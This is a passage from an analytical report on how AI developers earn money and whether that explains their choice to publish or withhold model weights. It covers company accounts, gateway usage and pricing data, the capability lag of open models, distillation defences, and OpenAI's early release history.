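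It is unclear how much revenue Anthropic has lost this way. The company estimates that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may be the cause. Some of those competitors publish weights, but OpenAI cut prices too. Anthropic's quarterly revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so customers' extra use outweighed the cuts many times over.

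Anthropic warns investors that others may copy its models, including by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic's concerns are that rivals could sell similar products more cheaply and could reproduce Claude's abilities without its safety controls. Anthropic also describes its weights as a target for state-sponsored theft. Publishing them would bring on both the commercial and the safety problems, so the warning doesn't help much in telling whether Anthropic withholds its weights for commercial or safety reasons.

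The S-1 is also a document for investors, who may care more about sales than about catastrophe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to bear costs for safety, to look as much like a normal business as possible. Legally, though, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit named in its charter. The profit inequality from the last section leaves out that public benefit.

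Anthropic estimates in its accounts that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Much of this may be unrelated to dangerous use, since the estimate includes breaches of commercial terms. Still, a closed developer loses paying customers when it enforces its rules, while a developer whose model runs on other people's machines loses no revenue from misuse there and cannot stop it by closing an account.

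### OpenAI and the counting of partner sales

OpenAI's figures come from press reports. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and that its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion by the end of November, roughly the same as two months before, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune cited in December.

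A different figure, $70 billion, had circulated in September. Axios later explained that someone had adjusted the number upward to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, when a customer buys a dollar's worth of tokens through a cloud company, OpenAI counts only the 20 cents or so that it receives, while Anthropic counts the whole dollar. Anthropic then records the cloud company's share as an expense.

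The choice can make a company look much larger or smaller. Suppose two developers each have $10 billion a year in sales to customers, half of it through clouds, and each keeps 20% of the cloud sales. One counts everything customers spend and reports revenue of $10 billion, while the other counts only what it keeps and reports $6 billion. If both make an operating profit of $1 billion, the first has a margin of 10% and the second 17%, even though their sales and profits are the same.

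The distortion is probably smaller than this for Anthropic. 陈 cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that cloud providers supplied over 40% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the second quarter, with their cut recorded under sales expenses. Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion. If that spending includes the cloud providers' cut, counting revenue as OpenAI does would lower Anthropic's figure by a fifth at most. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would still be well above OpenAI's.

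OpenAI doesn't publish a breakdown of its income as detailed as Anthropic's. Most of its income comes from ChatGPT subscriptions and API fees, but it has begun testing ads on ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans. If advertising grew large enough, OpenAI would start to resemble the invented advertiser.

### Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong within a day of each other in January 2026. Both publish the weights of their main language models, but neither made its money in quite the way one might expect of a company that does so.

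Zhipu mostly sells on-premises deployment, in which it installs a model on a customer's own machines and adapts it to the customer's work. According to its prospectus, this brought in 85% of its revenue of 191 million yuan (about $27 million) in the first half of 2025, and cloud use of its models brought in the other 15%. Zhipu spent about 1.6 billion yuan on research and development in those six months, more than eight times its revenue, and lost 2.4 billion yuan.

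Zhipu's gross margin was 50% overall, 59% for on-premises work and −0.4% for its cloud business. It therefore spent slightly more than a yuan to provide each yuan's worth of cloud service. Losing all its cloud customers to a rival host would have cost Zhipu almost nothing at the time. The inequality in the last section uses lost revenue, but a company with margins like these should use lost profit, and on that measure Zhipu had very little reason to keep its weights private.

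A customer that runs Zhipu's models on its own machines already has the weights. A contract may forbid it to pass them on, but it pays Zhipu to install and adapt the models, and it will still want those services when the weights are free, though other companies can offer them too.

Zhipu reported revenue of about 724 million yuan for full-year 2025, and the share from its cloud business had risen to roughly a quarter. If that business grows and becomes profitable, Zhipu will have more to lose by releasing its model weights.

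In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax earned 71% of its $53 million revenue from consumer apps, mainly Talkie, where people chat with invented characters, and Hailuo, which makes videos. The rest came from API use and other business services. The company spent about $180 million on research and development over the same period, more than three times its revenue.

The API and business services brought in less revenue than the apps but more gross profit. Their gross margin was 69%, compared with just under 5% for the apps, so they made roughly $11 million of gross profit and the apps made $2 million. MiniMax therefore made most of its gross profit from selling the use of models to other companies, and it still published language-model weights. It kept the video models behind Hailuo closed, and it sells API access to those too. The prospectus doesn't show how much API income came from models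 that anyone can download and how much came from models that only MiniMax can run.

MiniMax reported revenue of about $79 million for 2025, around a third of it from its API and business services. Anthropic took in more than that total roughly every twelve hours in the third quarter of 2026.

### Moonshot, Mistral and DeepSeek

The other well-known developers that publish weights are private companies, so outsiders learn about their income mostly from investors and interviews. Moonshot's annualized revenue of $1 billion in August 2026 is one such figure. Annualized revenue scales a short period's sales up to a full year, so the figure means that Moonshot was earning about $83 million a month, not that it had already earned $1 billion.

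Besides API fees and subscriptions, Moonshot has sought income from companies that host its models. After publishing Kimi K3's weights, it negotiated with cloud companies for up to 30% of what they earned from hosting the model, 陈 reports, and Amazon's cloud began offering K3 on 18 September. If Moonshot got close to 30%, its share of each partner sale would be larger than the roughly 20% that OpenAI receives for models whose weights are not public. A developer that publishes its weights can still earn money from hosts if its licence requires them to pay.

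Mistral, a French company, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that its annualized revenue had passed $400 million, up from about $20 million a year earlier. It sells API access, subscriptions to its assistant and installations on customers' own machines, but it doesn't disclose how much each brings in.

DeepSeek discloses even less. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that paid for its early work, so it had little need of customers at first. *亏了800亿的Anthropic冲刺IPO，其最大对手却想学DeepSeek了* (2026), an article on the news site Ifeng, reports that DeepSeek has since raised about 100 billion yuan (roughly $14 billion) while releasing more open models. Investors who put in that much will presumably want revenue at some point.

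DeepSeek did once publish a calculation that many people took for a profit margin. In *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025), it described one day of running its two main models at the end of February 2025. They occupied 226.75 machines on average, with eight Nvidia H800 chips in each. DeepSeek assumed that a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, which gives a daily cost of:

226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2 = $87,072

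During that day the models read 608 billion tokens and produced 168 billion. At the list prices of R1, the more expensive model, all those tokens would have brought in $562,027. The difference between that revenue and the day's cost is 545% of the cost, or about 85% of the revenue.

DeepSeek called this income theoretical because it assumes that everybody paid full price. The real amount was much lower. Many of the tokens came from V3, which was priced lower than R1, and DeepSeek gave discounts at night. Its website and app were free, so a large part of the traffic earned nothing. The costs are also incomplete, since they cover only the chips that were serving users and leave out training, research and staff.

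DeepSeek needed to collect only 15.5% of its theoretical revenue to cover the rent on its chips. A rival host that ran the same weights as efficiently could have charged a small fraction of R1's price without losing money on chips, and it would have had no training costs to recover. A high margin on serving an open-weight model is therefore hard to keep unless the developer runs the model better than others can or the licence prevents others from hosting it.

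### Meta, Alibaba, Nvidia and Google

Meta's revenue was about $201 billion in 2025, 98% of it from advertising. For a long time, the company spent little on models by comparison. Its generative AI groups had a 2024 budget of more than $900 million, according to court papers from *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit that authors brought over the use of their books in training. That was about half a percent of Meta's revenue that year, though it excludes computing equipment. Meta's total capital spending in 2025 was $72 billion, some of it on equipment for choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

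The same case revealed that Meta earned some money directly from its open-weight Llama models. According to a filing by the authors' lawyers, Meta had agreements that gave it a share of the revenue some hosting companies made from Llama. The filing didn't identify the companies that paid or the amounts. Other documents in the case included an internal forecast that generative AI would bring Meta $2 billion to $3 billion in 2025, which would have been under 2% of its revenue. That forecast covered more than Llama hosting and doesn't show what Meta actually received.

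As of late 2026, Meta has a closed model, Muse Wonder, and a weaker open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, which it released three days after the first. Patience (2026) argues in *Edition 15* of a newsletter on the AI business that Meta makes no money directly from either, and notes that it has no cloud business or corporate sales force through which to sell Muse Wonder. If so, Meta is withholding the weights of its best model even though it earns almost nothing from selling access. It may hope to earn access revenue later, or it may just want the model for its own apps.

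Cloud services brought in only 118 billion yuan of Alibaba's 996 billion yuan of revenue in the year to March 2025, although people discussing its Qwen models usually describe it as a cloud company. Most of the rest came from online shopping and other commerce. The cloud business is the part of Alibaba that benefits when people need machines to run Qwen. In February 2025, Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI equipment over three years. It doesn't report income from its own models separately from other cloud revenue, so the same total includes customers who rent its machines to run downloaded Qwen weights and customers who pay per token for a closed Qwen model.

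Nvidia is the simplest case. Its revenue was $216 billion in the year to January 2026, about 90% of it from chips and other equipment for data centres. In March 2026, Wired reported that Nvidia planned to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, an average of $5.2 billion a year, or 2.4% of that year's revenue. Every company that runs these free models on Nvidia's chips is a possible customer, so the models could pay for themselves if they increased demand for its equipment by even a few percent.

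Google fits this pattern less well. It earns about three-quarters of its revenue from advertising and most of the rest from subscriptions, devices and cloud services. It could therefore afford to give its models away, but it keeps its strongest models, Gemini, closed.

Some of these companies also own part of a closed developer. Amazon gives away Ergo's weights but holds a stake in Anthropic. According to 陈, that stake produced a paper gain of $53 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Amazon benefits from cheap models through its cloud business and from expensive ones through its investment.

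### The companies compared

The table gives the most recent income breakdown described above. When a company's latest releases are hard to rank, the last column names the model and year.

| Developer | Main income | Share from model access | Are its strongest model's weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Usage fees and subscriptions | Nearly all | No |
| OpenAI | Subscriptions and API fees | Most | No |
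| Moonshot | API fees and subscriptions | Probably most | Yes |
| MiniMax | Consumer apps | About a third from API and business services, plus app subscriptions (2025) | Yes for language (M2.5, 2026), no for video |
| Zhipu | On-premises deployment | About a quarter (2025) | Yes (GLM-5, 2026) |
| Mistral | API fees, subscriptions and installations | Unknown | Yes (Large 3, 2025) |
| DeepSeek | Unknown | Unknown | Yes (V4, 2026) |
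| Meta | Advertising | Almost none | No |
| Google | Advertising | Unknown, but a minority | No |
| Alibaba | Online commerce, then cloud | Unknown, but a minority | No (Qwen3-Max, 2025) |
| Nvidia | Chips | Almost none | Yes |

About half the developers in this table fit the claim that those that depend on access revenue withhold their best weights and the others release them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia fit it, as does Zhipu if on-premises work counts as other income. Moonshot depends on selling access but publishes its best model, and MiniMax does the same with its language models. Meta and Google withhold their best weights although they depend on advertising, and Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed.

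Access revenue explains the pattern better when measured as an amount instead of a share. Anthropic took in $17 billion in a quarter and OpenAI $10 billion. Moonshot was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, Mistral $400 million, and Zhipu and MiniMax about $100 million or less. The startups that publish their weights had much less revenue to lose than the developers that keep theirs private. Using the amount is also closer to what the inequality predicts, since the inequality compares sums of money. But rank could explain the pattern just as well.

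Meta doesn't fit this version either, because Muse Wonder had little or no revenue to protect when Meta decided to keep it closed. Anthropic in 2023 presents the same problem. Managers decide whether to release a model based on what they expect to earn, but accounts only record past earnings.

The table also covers only eleven companies, which differ in more than income. All four Chinese startups in it publish weights, so nationality separates them from Anthropic and OpenAI as clearly as revenue does. The figures come from different years, and some are annualized while others are actual receipts. For all four large companies, income from models is either tiny or not reported separately from the rest of the business.

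Low access revenue can also be a result of publishing weights, rather than the reason for it, because other hosts may be serving the developer's customers. Zhipu's thin cloud business in 2025 could be an example, or it could just reflect a price war among Chinese developers. Zhipu's accounts don't show which, because they don't include the tokens that other companies sold using its models.

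## What prices and usage show

Company accounts don't show how much of its access revenue a developer keeps after it publishes a model's weights. The fraction is roughly:

share of use the developer still serves × (new price / old price) × (new total use / old total use)

Suppose that publishing a model halves its price and doubles its use, and that the developer serves 60% of that use while other hosts serve the rest. The developer then loses 40% of its access revenue, like the hypothetical API seller. To lose no more than 7%, it would need total use to slightly more than triple.

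Prices are public, and a few companies publish usage figures. After a developer releases a model's weights, the share of usage it still serves itself is much harder to find, so the evidence gives only a rough idea of how much revenue the developer loses by releasing them.

### Many tokens, less money

Much of the usage data comes from gateways, services that pass a customer's requests on to models from many developers. On the gateway run by Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, open-weight models processed 56% of tokens in August 2026 but accounted for only 14% of estimated spending, as Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*. Their share of tokens had been under 10% in December 2025. By October 2026 it was above 70%, according to heise online (2026).

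OpenRouter, a larger gateway, shows a similar split. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models accounted for 78% of tokens in the week of 23 November, while closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. The table adds earlier months from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The last column is calculated from the two before it.

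| Gateway and period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Average price of a closed token, relative to an open one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% | About 10 times or more |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | 6 times |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% | 7.8 times |
| OpenRouter, late November 2026 | 78% | A little over 25% | About 10 times |

These ratios exaggerate what a developer gives up by publishing weights, because many of the open-weight tokens come from small, cheap models. The most popular model on OpenRouter, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, uses only 16 billion of its 552 billion weights for each token. Zhang (2026) reports in *人类已经不是 AI 最大的用户*, an article on the Chinese technology site ifanr, that customers paid about $0.02 per million tokens for the DeepSeek model and $0.59 for Claude Opus 5.5. DeepSeek would have charged less than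 Anthropic for such a model even if it had not published the weights.

Comparing models of about the same ability is more useful. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two 2025 papers that found open-weight models 70–90% cheaper than equally capable closed ones. The analyst firm RedMonk found a smaller difference in *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, where Kimi K3 costs about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8, which had a comparable score on one widely used index. If these gaps came entirely from releasing the weights, the price ratio in the formula would be between 0.1 and 0.5. But Moonshot, which develops Kimi K3, is less well known than Anthropic and might have had to charge less anyway.

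Customers have also started using open-weight models for more expensive work. Until June, these models accounted for less than 4% of customer spending through Vercel. Their share rose in July, and Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 accounted for all of the increase, at more than eleven times DeepSeek's average price per token. Zhang reports that Anthropic's share of spending on programming through OpenRouter fell from 76% in January to 39% in November. Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek together had 34%, up from 4% a year earlier.

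Anthropic lost that share of spending without releasing any weights. Good free models reduce the revenue that a closed developer is protecting, as the economic models suggested. The remaining revenue is concentrated in the developer's best models. In October and November, Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 3.5% of the tokens that OpenRouter's customers used to write software, but 27% of what they spent on those tokens.

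Vercel's spending figures are estimates. For July, it priced every request at the developer's list price, so the figures don't reflect discounts or the lower prices some hosts charge. It also counted only four developers as open-weight (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu), which leaves out models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Nvidia's Nemotron. If Vercel used the same method in August, a rise in DeepSeek's list prices that month would have increased the estimated open-weight share of spending, even if some customers paid other hosts less for the same models.

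### What the gateways miss

People who choose a gateway, which makes it easy to change models, are probably more willing than most to try a cheap one. Many of them run agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task. OpenRouter estimates that agents sent 79% of its tokens in November but made 21% of the requests. An agent sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at each step, and the average agent request in October was about 24 times as long as a human one. The token shares therefore mostly reflect long automated jobs, where a small difference in price adds up quickly.

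The gateways are also small compared with the whole market. OpenRouter processed 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November, at an average price of about $0.14 per million paid tokens. Its customers spent at most about $35 million that week, while Anthropic took in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. Open-weight traffic also bypasses the gateways. The hosting provider Fireworks said in early November that it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models customized for its clients, more than OpenRouter's daily total for all models. Lambert (2026) reports the Fireworks figure in *How big is the open model economy today?* and calls all current measurements of open-model use "incredibly imprecise."

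Evidence from ordinary companies suggests that closed developers have lost less business than the token shares imply. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, Kulp (2026) reports that in August Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, called the growth of business spending on open-weight models "marginal but meaningful". Smartsheet, a work-management company, mostly uses Anthropic and Amazon models and is exploring open-weight ones. Its head told Kulp he thought most software vendors were considering open-weight models as protection against price changes. Some startups have gone further. The AI assistant company Lindy announced that it was replacing Claude Sonnet with DeepSeek V4 Flash to save money. Frank uses this example in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* to argue against restrictions on open models.

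A survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData counts developers instead of tokens. Among about 1,400 respondents, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. These figures imply that every respondent used at least one kind, so they describe developers who already use AI models, not developers in general. The survey also gives a hobbyist who tried a small model once the same weight as an engineer at a bank that spends millions on AI.

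The same survey found that open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The most common difficulties with open models were computing costs (27%), security or compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%). Only 17% of respondents said the models weren't good enough. Mozilla promotes open-source software, so it had little reason to exaggerate these difficulties. The results suggest that some customers pay a closed developer partly to avoid running a model themselves. A developer that publishes its weights can still sell that convenience, but so can every other company that hosts the model.

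### One model, fifty sellers

Rival hosts have no training costs to recover, so they can profit at any price above the cost of running the model. A gateway can send customers to whichever host is cheapest. If all hosts ran the model equally well, they would undercut one another until the price was close to the most efficient host's cost. The developer would then earn almost nothing towards the cost of training.

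DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash 1017 on 17 October 2026. A day later, eleven hosts were selling access to it, according to ModelIndex.ai's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 API Pricing & Speed* (2026). The table shows prices from three of them, in dollars per million tokens, along with the higher list price in Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*. Cached input is text that the host processed in an earlier request and doesn't have to process again.

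| Host | New input | Cached input | Output | 1,000 agent requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra ("flex" service) | 0.078 | 0.002 | 0.235 | $0.97 |
| Relace | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.60 | $1.55 |
| InferenceNet | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.50 | $1.69 |
| Artificial Analysis' listed price | 0.30 | 0.006 | 1.20 | $3.86 |

The last column uses OpenRouter's averages for agents in the autumn of 2026. The average request has 86,200 tokens, about 900 of them output, and 91% of the input is cached. Relace charges the least for new input, but DeepInfra is cheaper for this kind of work because it charges so little for output and cached input. Its flex service was available only 94.6% of the time, compared with 100% for the other two.

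Zhang reports that by the end of November fifty hosts were competing to sell the model through OpenRouter, but the average price customers paid still ranged from $0.0064 to $0.107 per million tokens. Customers also care about how quickly an answer starts and how reliably the model uses tools, and some insist that the host keep no record of their data. Accounts with that requirement made up 22% of spending on OpenRouter, up from 9% a year earlier.

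The cheapest versions may also be slightly different products. On 10 October, two hosts, OpenInference and Relace, charged half a cent per million input tokens for an older model, according to *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), also from ModelIndex.ai. Both had compressed the model to about half a byte per weight, which can make answers worse. OpenInference charged $0.27 per million output tokens, but took more than five seconds to start answering and produced only 15 tokens a second. Relace was much faster but charged $1.28 per million output tokens.

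A developer can therefore keep some customers by running its own model better than other companies do. DeepSeek seems to have an advantage in caching. On its own service, 99% of agents' input tokens were cached, compared with OpenRouter's average of 91%. At the price Artificial Analysis lists, that difference would cut the cost of a thousand agent requests from $3.86 to $1.85, which is close to what Relace and InferenceNet charge, despite the high list price.

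DeepSeek raised its prices on 16 August 2026, even though it had published its models' weights and other companies could host them. Output prices rose to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, depending on the model, and Mozilla calls this the first list-price rise for an open model. DeepSeek may have had more customers than its chips could serve, or its old prices may have been too low to cover its costs. Customers could still use the same models through other hosts, and by October V4 Flash 0731 had 29 hosts.

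It is difficult to tell whether DeepSeek lost much business because of the price rise. Its models accounted for 65% of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter in November, but that figure includes tokens sold by other hosts. In 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), DeepSeek's models account for 46% of open-weight tokens and 31% of open-weight spending over the full year, but these figures also include other hosts' sales. A record of which companies served the tokens would show DeepSeek's own share.

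Daily price records don't help much. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026) attributes price changes on OpenRouter to DeepSeek. It also recorded the input price of V4.1 Flash 1017 falling from $0.15 to $0.03 and returning to $0.15 within five days in November. A change in which host OpenRouter was showing would explain those swings better than two price changes by DeepSeek.

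Competition among hosts is only one reason AI got cheaper. OpenRouter's average price per token fell by 84% between early January and late November. According to 凤凰网科技, more caching accounted for 33 percentage points of that fall, the shift to open-weight models for 28, a larger share of input tokens for 16, and cheaper new models for only 3. Vercel's average price also fell, by 13.6% in July, but it would hardly have changed if customers had kept using the same mix of models as in June. It fell by another 23.2% in August, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026).

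### How long a lead can be sold

Developers can charge more for a closed model as long as nobody can get an equally good one for free. The research organization Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score to track how far behind open-weight models are. In September 2026, it estimated their average gap at 8 points, or about four months of progress. The gap on 1 September was 5 points, which is about two and a half months if points and months are roughly proportional.

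Mozilla calculated the lag in a different way, with data from METR, an independent organization that tests AI models. METR measures how long a task would take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted one trend to closed models and another to open-weight ones, and found the open-weight models about 4.4 months behind. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months on this measure, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight one:

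2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 1.74

The task length for open-weight models doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months, but that forecast is risky because one strong closed release can widen the gap again. In Raschka's newer comparison, from December, the best open-weight model is 93 days behind. This is shorter than either September estimate, but it comes from a different index and concerns a single model, so it doesn't show that the lag is shrinking.

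The lag also depends on the task. Kimi K3 ranked first in a test of website coding when it came out, so some customers had no reason to pay more for a closed model. In a test of professional work such as reports and analysis, Claude Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of K3, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 63% of direct comparisons. In a test of finding several facts in a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. A closed developer can probably charge extra for this kind of work for much longer than four months.

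A short lead over free models makes it harder to recover the cost of training. Suppose a developer spends $600 million on a model and has to earn it back before a free model catches up. If that takes four months, the developer needs $150 million a month above the cost of serving customers, and if it takes two, $300 million. A developer with a shorter lead could charge more at the start, spend less on training or release its next model sooner. Some customers will stay afterward because of contracts or habit, but the developer will struggle to keep charging them the original price.

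Customers tend to leave old models quickly. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that models in Vercel's data have a half-life of six weeks. On OpenRouter, 84% of tokens in November went to models less than three months old. If use of a model starts at its peak and halves every six weeks, about 87% of its lifetime use comes in the first four months. A closed developer that keeps releasing new models can therefore sell most of each one's lifetime use before an open-weight rival catches up.

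The same calculation can be used to estimate the value of a short period of exclusive sales. RedMonk notes that Chinese developers usually publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers, when they do publish, often wait a hundred days or more. With a six-week half-life, the first 10 to 14 days account for 15–21% of a model's lifetime use, and the first hundred days for about 81%. The true share for the first two weeks is probably lower, because use often grows after launch. Daily use of Kimi K3 on Vercel, for example, tripled between its launch week and the end of July. RedMonk believes these delays used to be mainly for safety reviews and are now more often commercial.

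These figures show that a closed model has little revenue left to lose after four months. That makes it harder to explain by access revenue alone why developers such as Anthropic commonly keep the weights of their old models private. Anthropic may worry that cheap copies of an old model would compete with its smaller new ones, or that the weights would reveal useful technical details. It may also have safety concerns.

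Customers on Vercel, where changing models takes one line of code, also seem to develop little attachment to a model. Three in four teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July changed at least a tenth of their mix of models. Claude Fable 5 returned to the market on 1 July after a three-week suspension under US export controls. Its daily use soon returned almost exactly to its previous level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had never used it before.

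This suggests a low value of k, which in Xu and colleagues' economic model measures how strongly past use of a developer's model ties a customer to that developer. When k is low, a developer gains little by cutting its price to win loyalty and has to keep offering a better or cheaper model. But gateway users may be unusually willing to switch, so k could be higher among companies that buy directly from developers.

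### What bond markets did around releases

Björkegren looked for signs that investors expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently. The study covers 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed. It tracks yields on long-term US government bonds (the returns investors get from lending to the government) from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after.

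Yields fell by about 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) around the median closed release and rose by about the same amount around the median open-weight release. Overall, the releases had roughly no net effect. Björkegren also estimated average changes with a regression that accounted for the general trend in yields and for days close to more than one release, and found the same pattern, slightly stronger.

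Yields can rise when investors expect faster growth, because people who expect to be richer have less reason to save. They can also rise when investors see a greater chance of extreme abundance or catastrophe, since saving is less useful in either case. So the results could mean investors expect open models to spread the benefits of AI more widely, or think open models are more dangerous. Björkegren also suggests a simpler explanation, that companies borrow more to build their own systems after an open release.

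There were few releases, and they came close together. Each window has 31 trading days, so the 47 windows add up to 1,457 days in a period of fewer than 800. The regression separates overlapping releases by assuming that their effects add up. The difference between open and closed releases was more reliable than the rise around open ones, which in some tests was hard to distinguish from the trend. Open and closed releases may also have come at different times for other reasons, although Björkegren found no clear difference between Chinese and other open-weight models, or between models close to the frontier and those further behind.

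None of this measures what a developer earns. Share prices would be more informative. Björkegren found hints that US technology companies closely associated with AI did worse around open releases, but the results were too noisy to support a firm conclusion. Share prices can also mislead. RedMonk recalls that Nvidia temporarily lost more than half a trillion dollars in market value about a month after DeepSeek published a strong model in December 2024. The complement argument implies that a good free model should help a chipmaker, but investors apparently thought cheaper AI would need fewer chips. Nvidia's revenue has grown since then.

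### Selling answers that can train a rival

A closed developer can keep its weights private but has to give customers the model's answers. A rival can collect those answers in bulk and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. If the answers include the reasoning the model writes before its conclusion, the rival can train on that too. Developers also often distil their own models. RedMonk cites Google's Gemma, distilled from Gemini, and Anthropic's Haiku, distilled from Opus.

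Distillation by a competitor can cost the seller far more than the competitor pays. Suppose a rival spends $1 million on tokens and uses them to catch up a month sooner. If the seller's lead was earning it $150 million a month above serving costs, it could lose most of that for the month. Developers' terms of service usually forbid this kind of distillation. RedMonk explains that American developers rely on those terms because it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's output or weights.

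On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks, according to a Reuters report from November. Distillation is a standard technique, but this defense doesn't address the complaint that the companies broke the terms under which they bought access.

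*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic made its models' reasoning harder to extract and built a system to detect customers who collect answers in bulk. The company limits how much suspected distillers can buy, charges them for some requests that return nothing useful, or closes their accounts. Anthropic says these measures cut the reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90–99% and led it to ban tens of thousands of accounts.

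Anthropic acknowledges that the defences have cost it some API revenue, may disrupt legitimate customers, and took a lot of engineering work. It also worries that distillers will move to developers and cloud services with weaker protection, so it has asked others to adopt similar measures. A developer that has published its weights can't use any of these defences against someone running the model on their own machines. It also has less to protect, since its rivals can already copy the model itself.

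Distillation weakens the commercial case for keeping weights private, because a closed developer loses part of its lead just by selling access. Sources disagree about how much it loses. One US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason for how far Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. RedMonk described the accusations behind a proposed US ban in July as unsubstantiated.

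Anthropic's evidence shows that people tried to extract a great deal from its models, but not how much any Chinese model improved as a result. Kimi K3 ranked first in website coding, which is a reason to doubt that copying explains everything, since a model that only imitated others would be unlikely to beat them. Kimi K3 could still have learned much of its general ability from other models' answers and improved on them in one area. The lag fits either view, because a developer can't start distilling a stronger model until that model goes on sale.

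Anthropic's new defences may make it possible to test whether distillation is the main reason open-weight models catch up. If it is, and the defences work as well as Anthropic reports, the lag should grow for models trained after October 2026, unless distillers get what they need from other developers. Kimi K3.1 Pro can't be used for this test because Moonshot began selling it that month.

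## How OpenAI and Meta changed their release policies

OpenAI released the weights of its best language model in 2019 and has kept those of its best models private since. Meta became the leading American publisher of weights by giving away its Llama models, then kept its next flagship model private and began charging for it. Nationality can't explain either reversal, because both companies were American throughout. Nor can a change of leadership explain Meta's, since Mark Zuckerberg has always run the company.

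The order of events matters most in explaining why a company stopped publishing model weights. If it had already begun to sell access, avoiding lost revenue is a plausible reason. A company that had nothing to sell when it stopped either had another reason or had managers who were thinking about future sales.

### OpenAI before it had a product

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. About three weeks later, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Elon Musk, a co-founder, that "it will make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. Musk replied "Yup," according to InformationWeek's *OpenAI Claps Back at Musk Lawsuit, Releases Private Emails*. Sutskever's concern was that someone unscrupulous with a lot of computing power could use OpenAI's published work to build an unsafe AI. In the same email, he favoured sharing everything for the time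 being "for recruitment purposes", a phrase quoted in TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI*.

OpenAI chose which of these emails to publish. It released them in March 2024 in response to a lawsuit in which Musk accused it of abandoning open-source technology for Microsoft's benefit (Fortune, 2024). They are still useful evidence because Sutskever wrote his years before OpenAI had any revenue to protect. By the end of 2018, according to other emails in the release, Musk was telling OpenAI's leaders that they needed billions of dollars a year.

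In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version. It said people might use the full model to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November.

OpenAI's finances changed while it was withholding the full version of GPT-2. In March 2019, it set up a "capped-profit" company, whose first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. Anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. OpenAI published the whole model four months later, which suggests that new investors were not the reason for withholding it.

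Safety concerns explain the sequence better. By November, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had built their own version of GPT-2 using about $50,000 of computing, so keeping the original private no longer offered much protection. OpenAI also reported finding no strong evidence of misuse. But OpenAI lost no sales by publishing GPT-2, so the episode isn't evidence of what it would have done if safety and revenue had pointed in different directions.

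When OpenAI announced Microsoft's investment, it was already planning to license some of its technology through Microsoft. It said that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs, but that doing so would change its focus. It launched a product eleven months later.

### GPT-3 goes on sale

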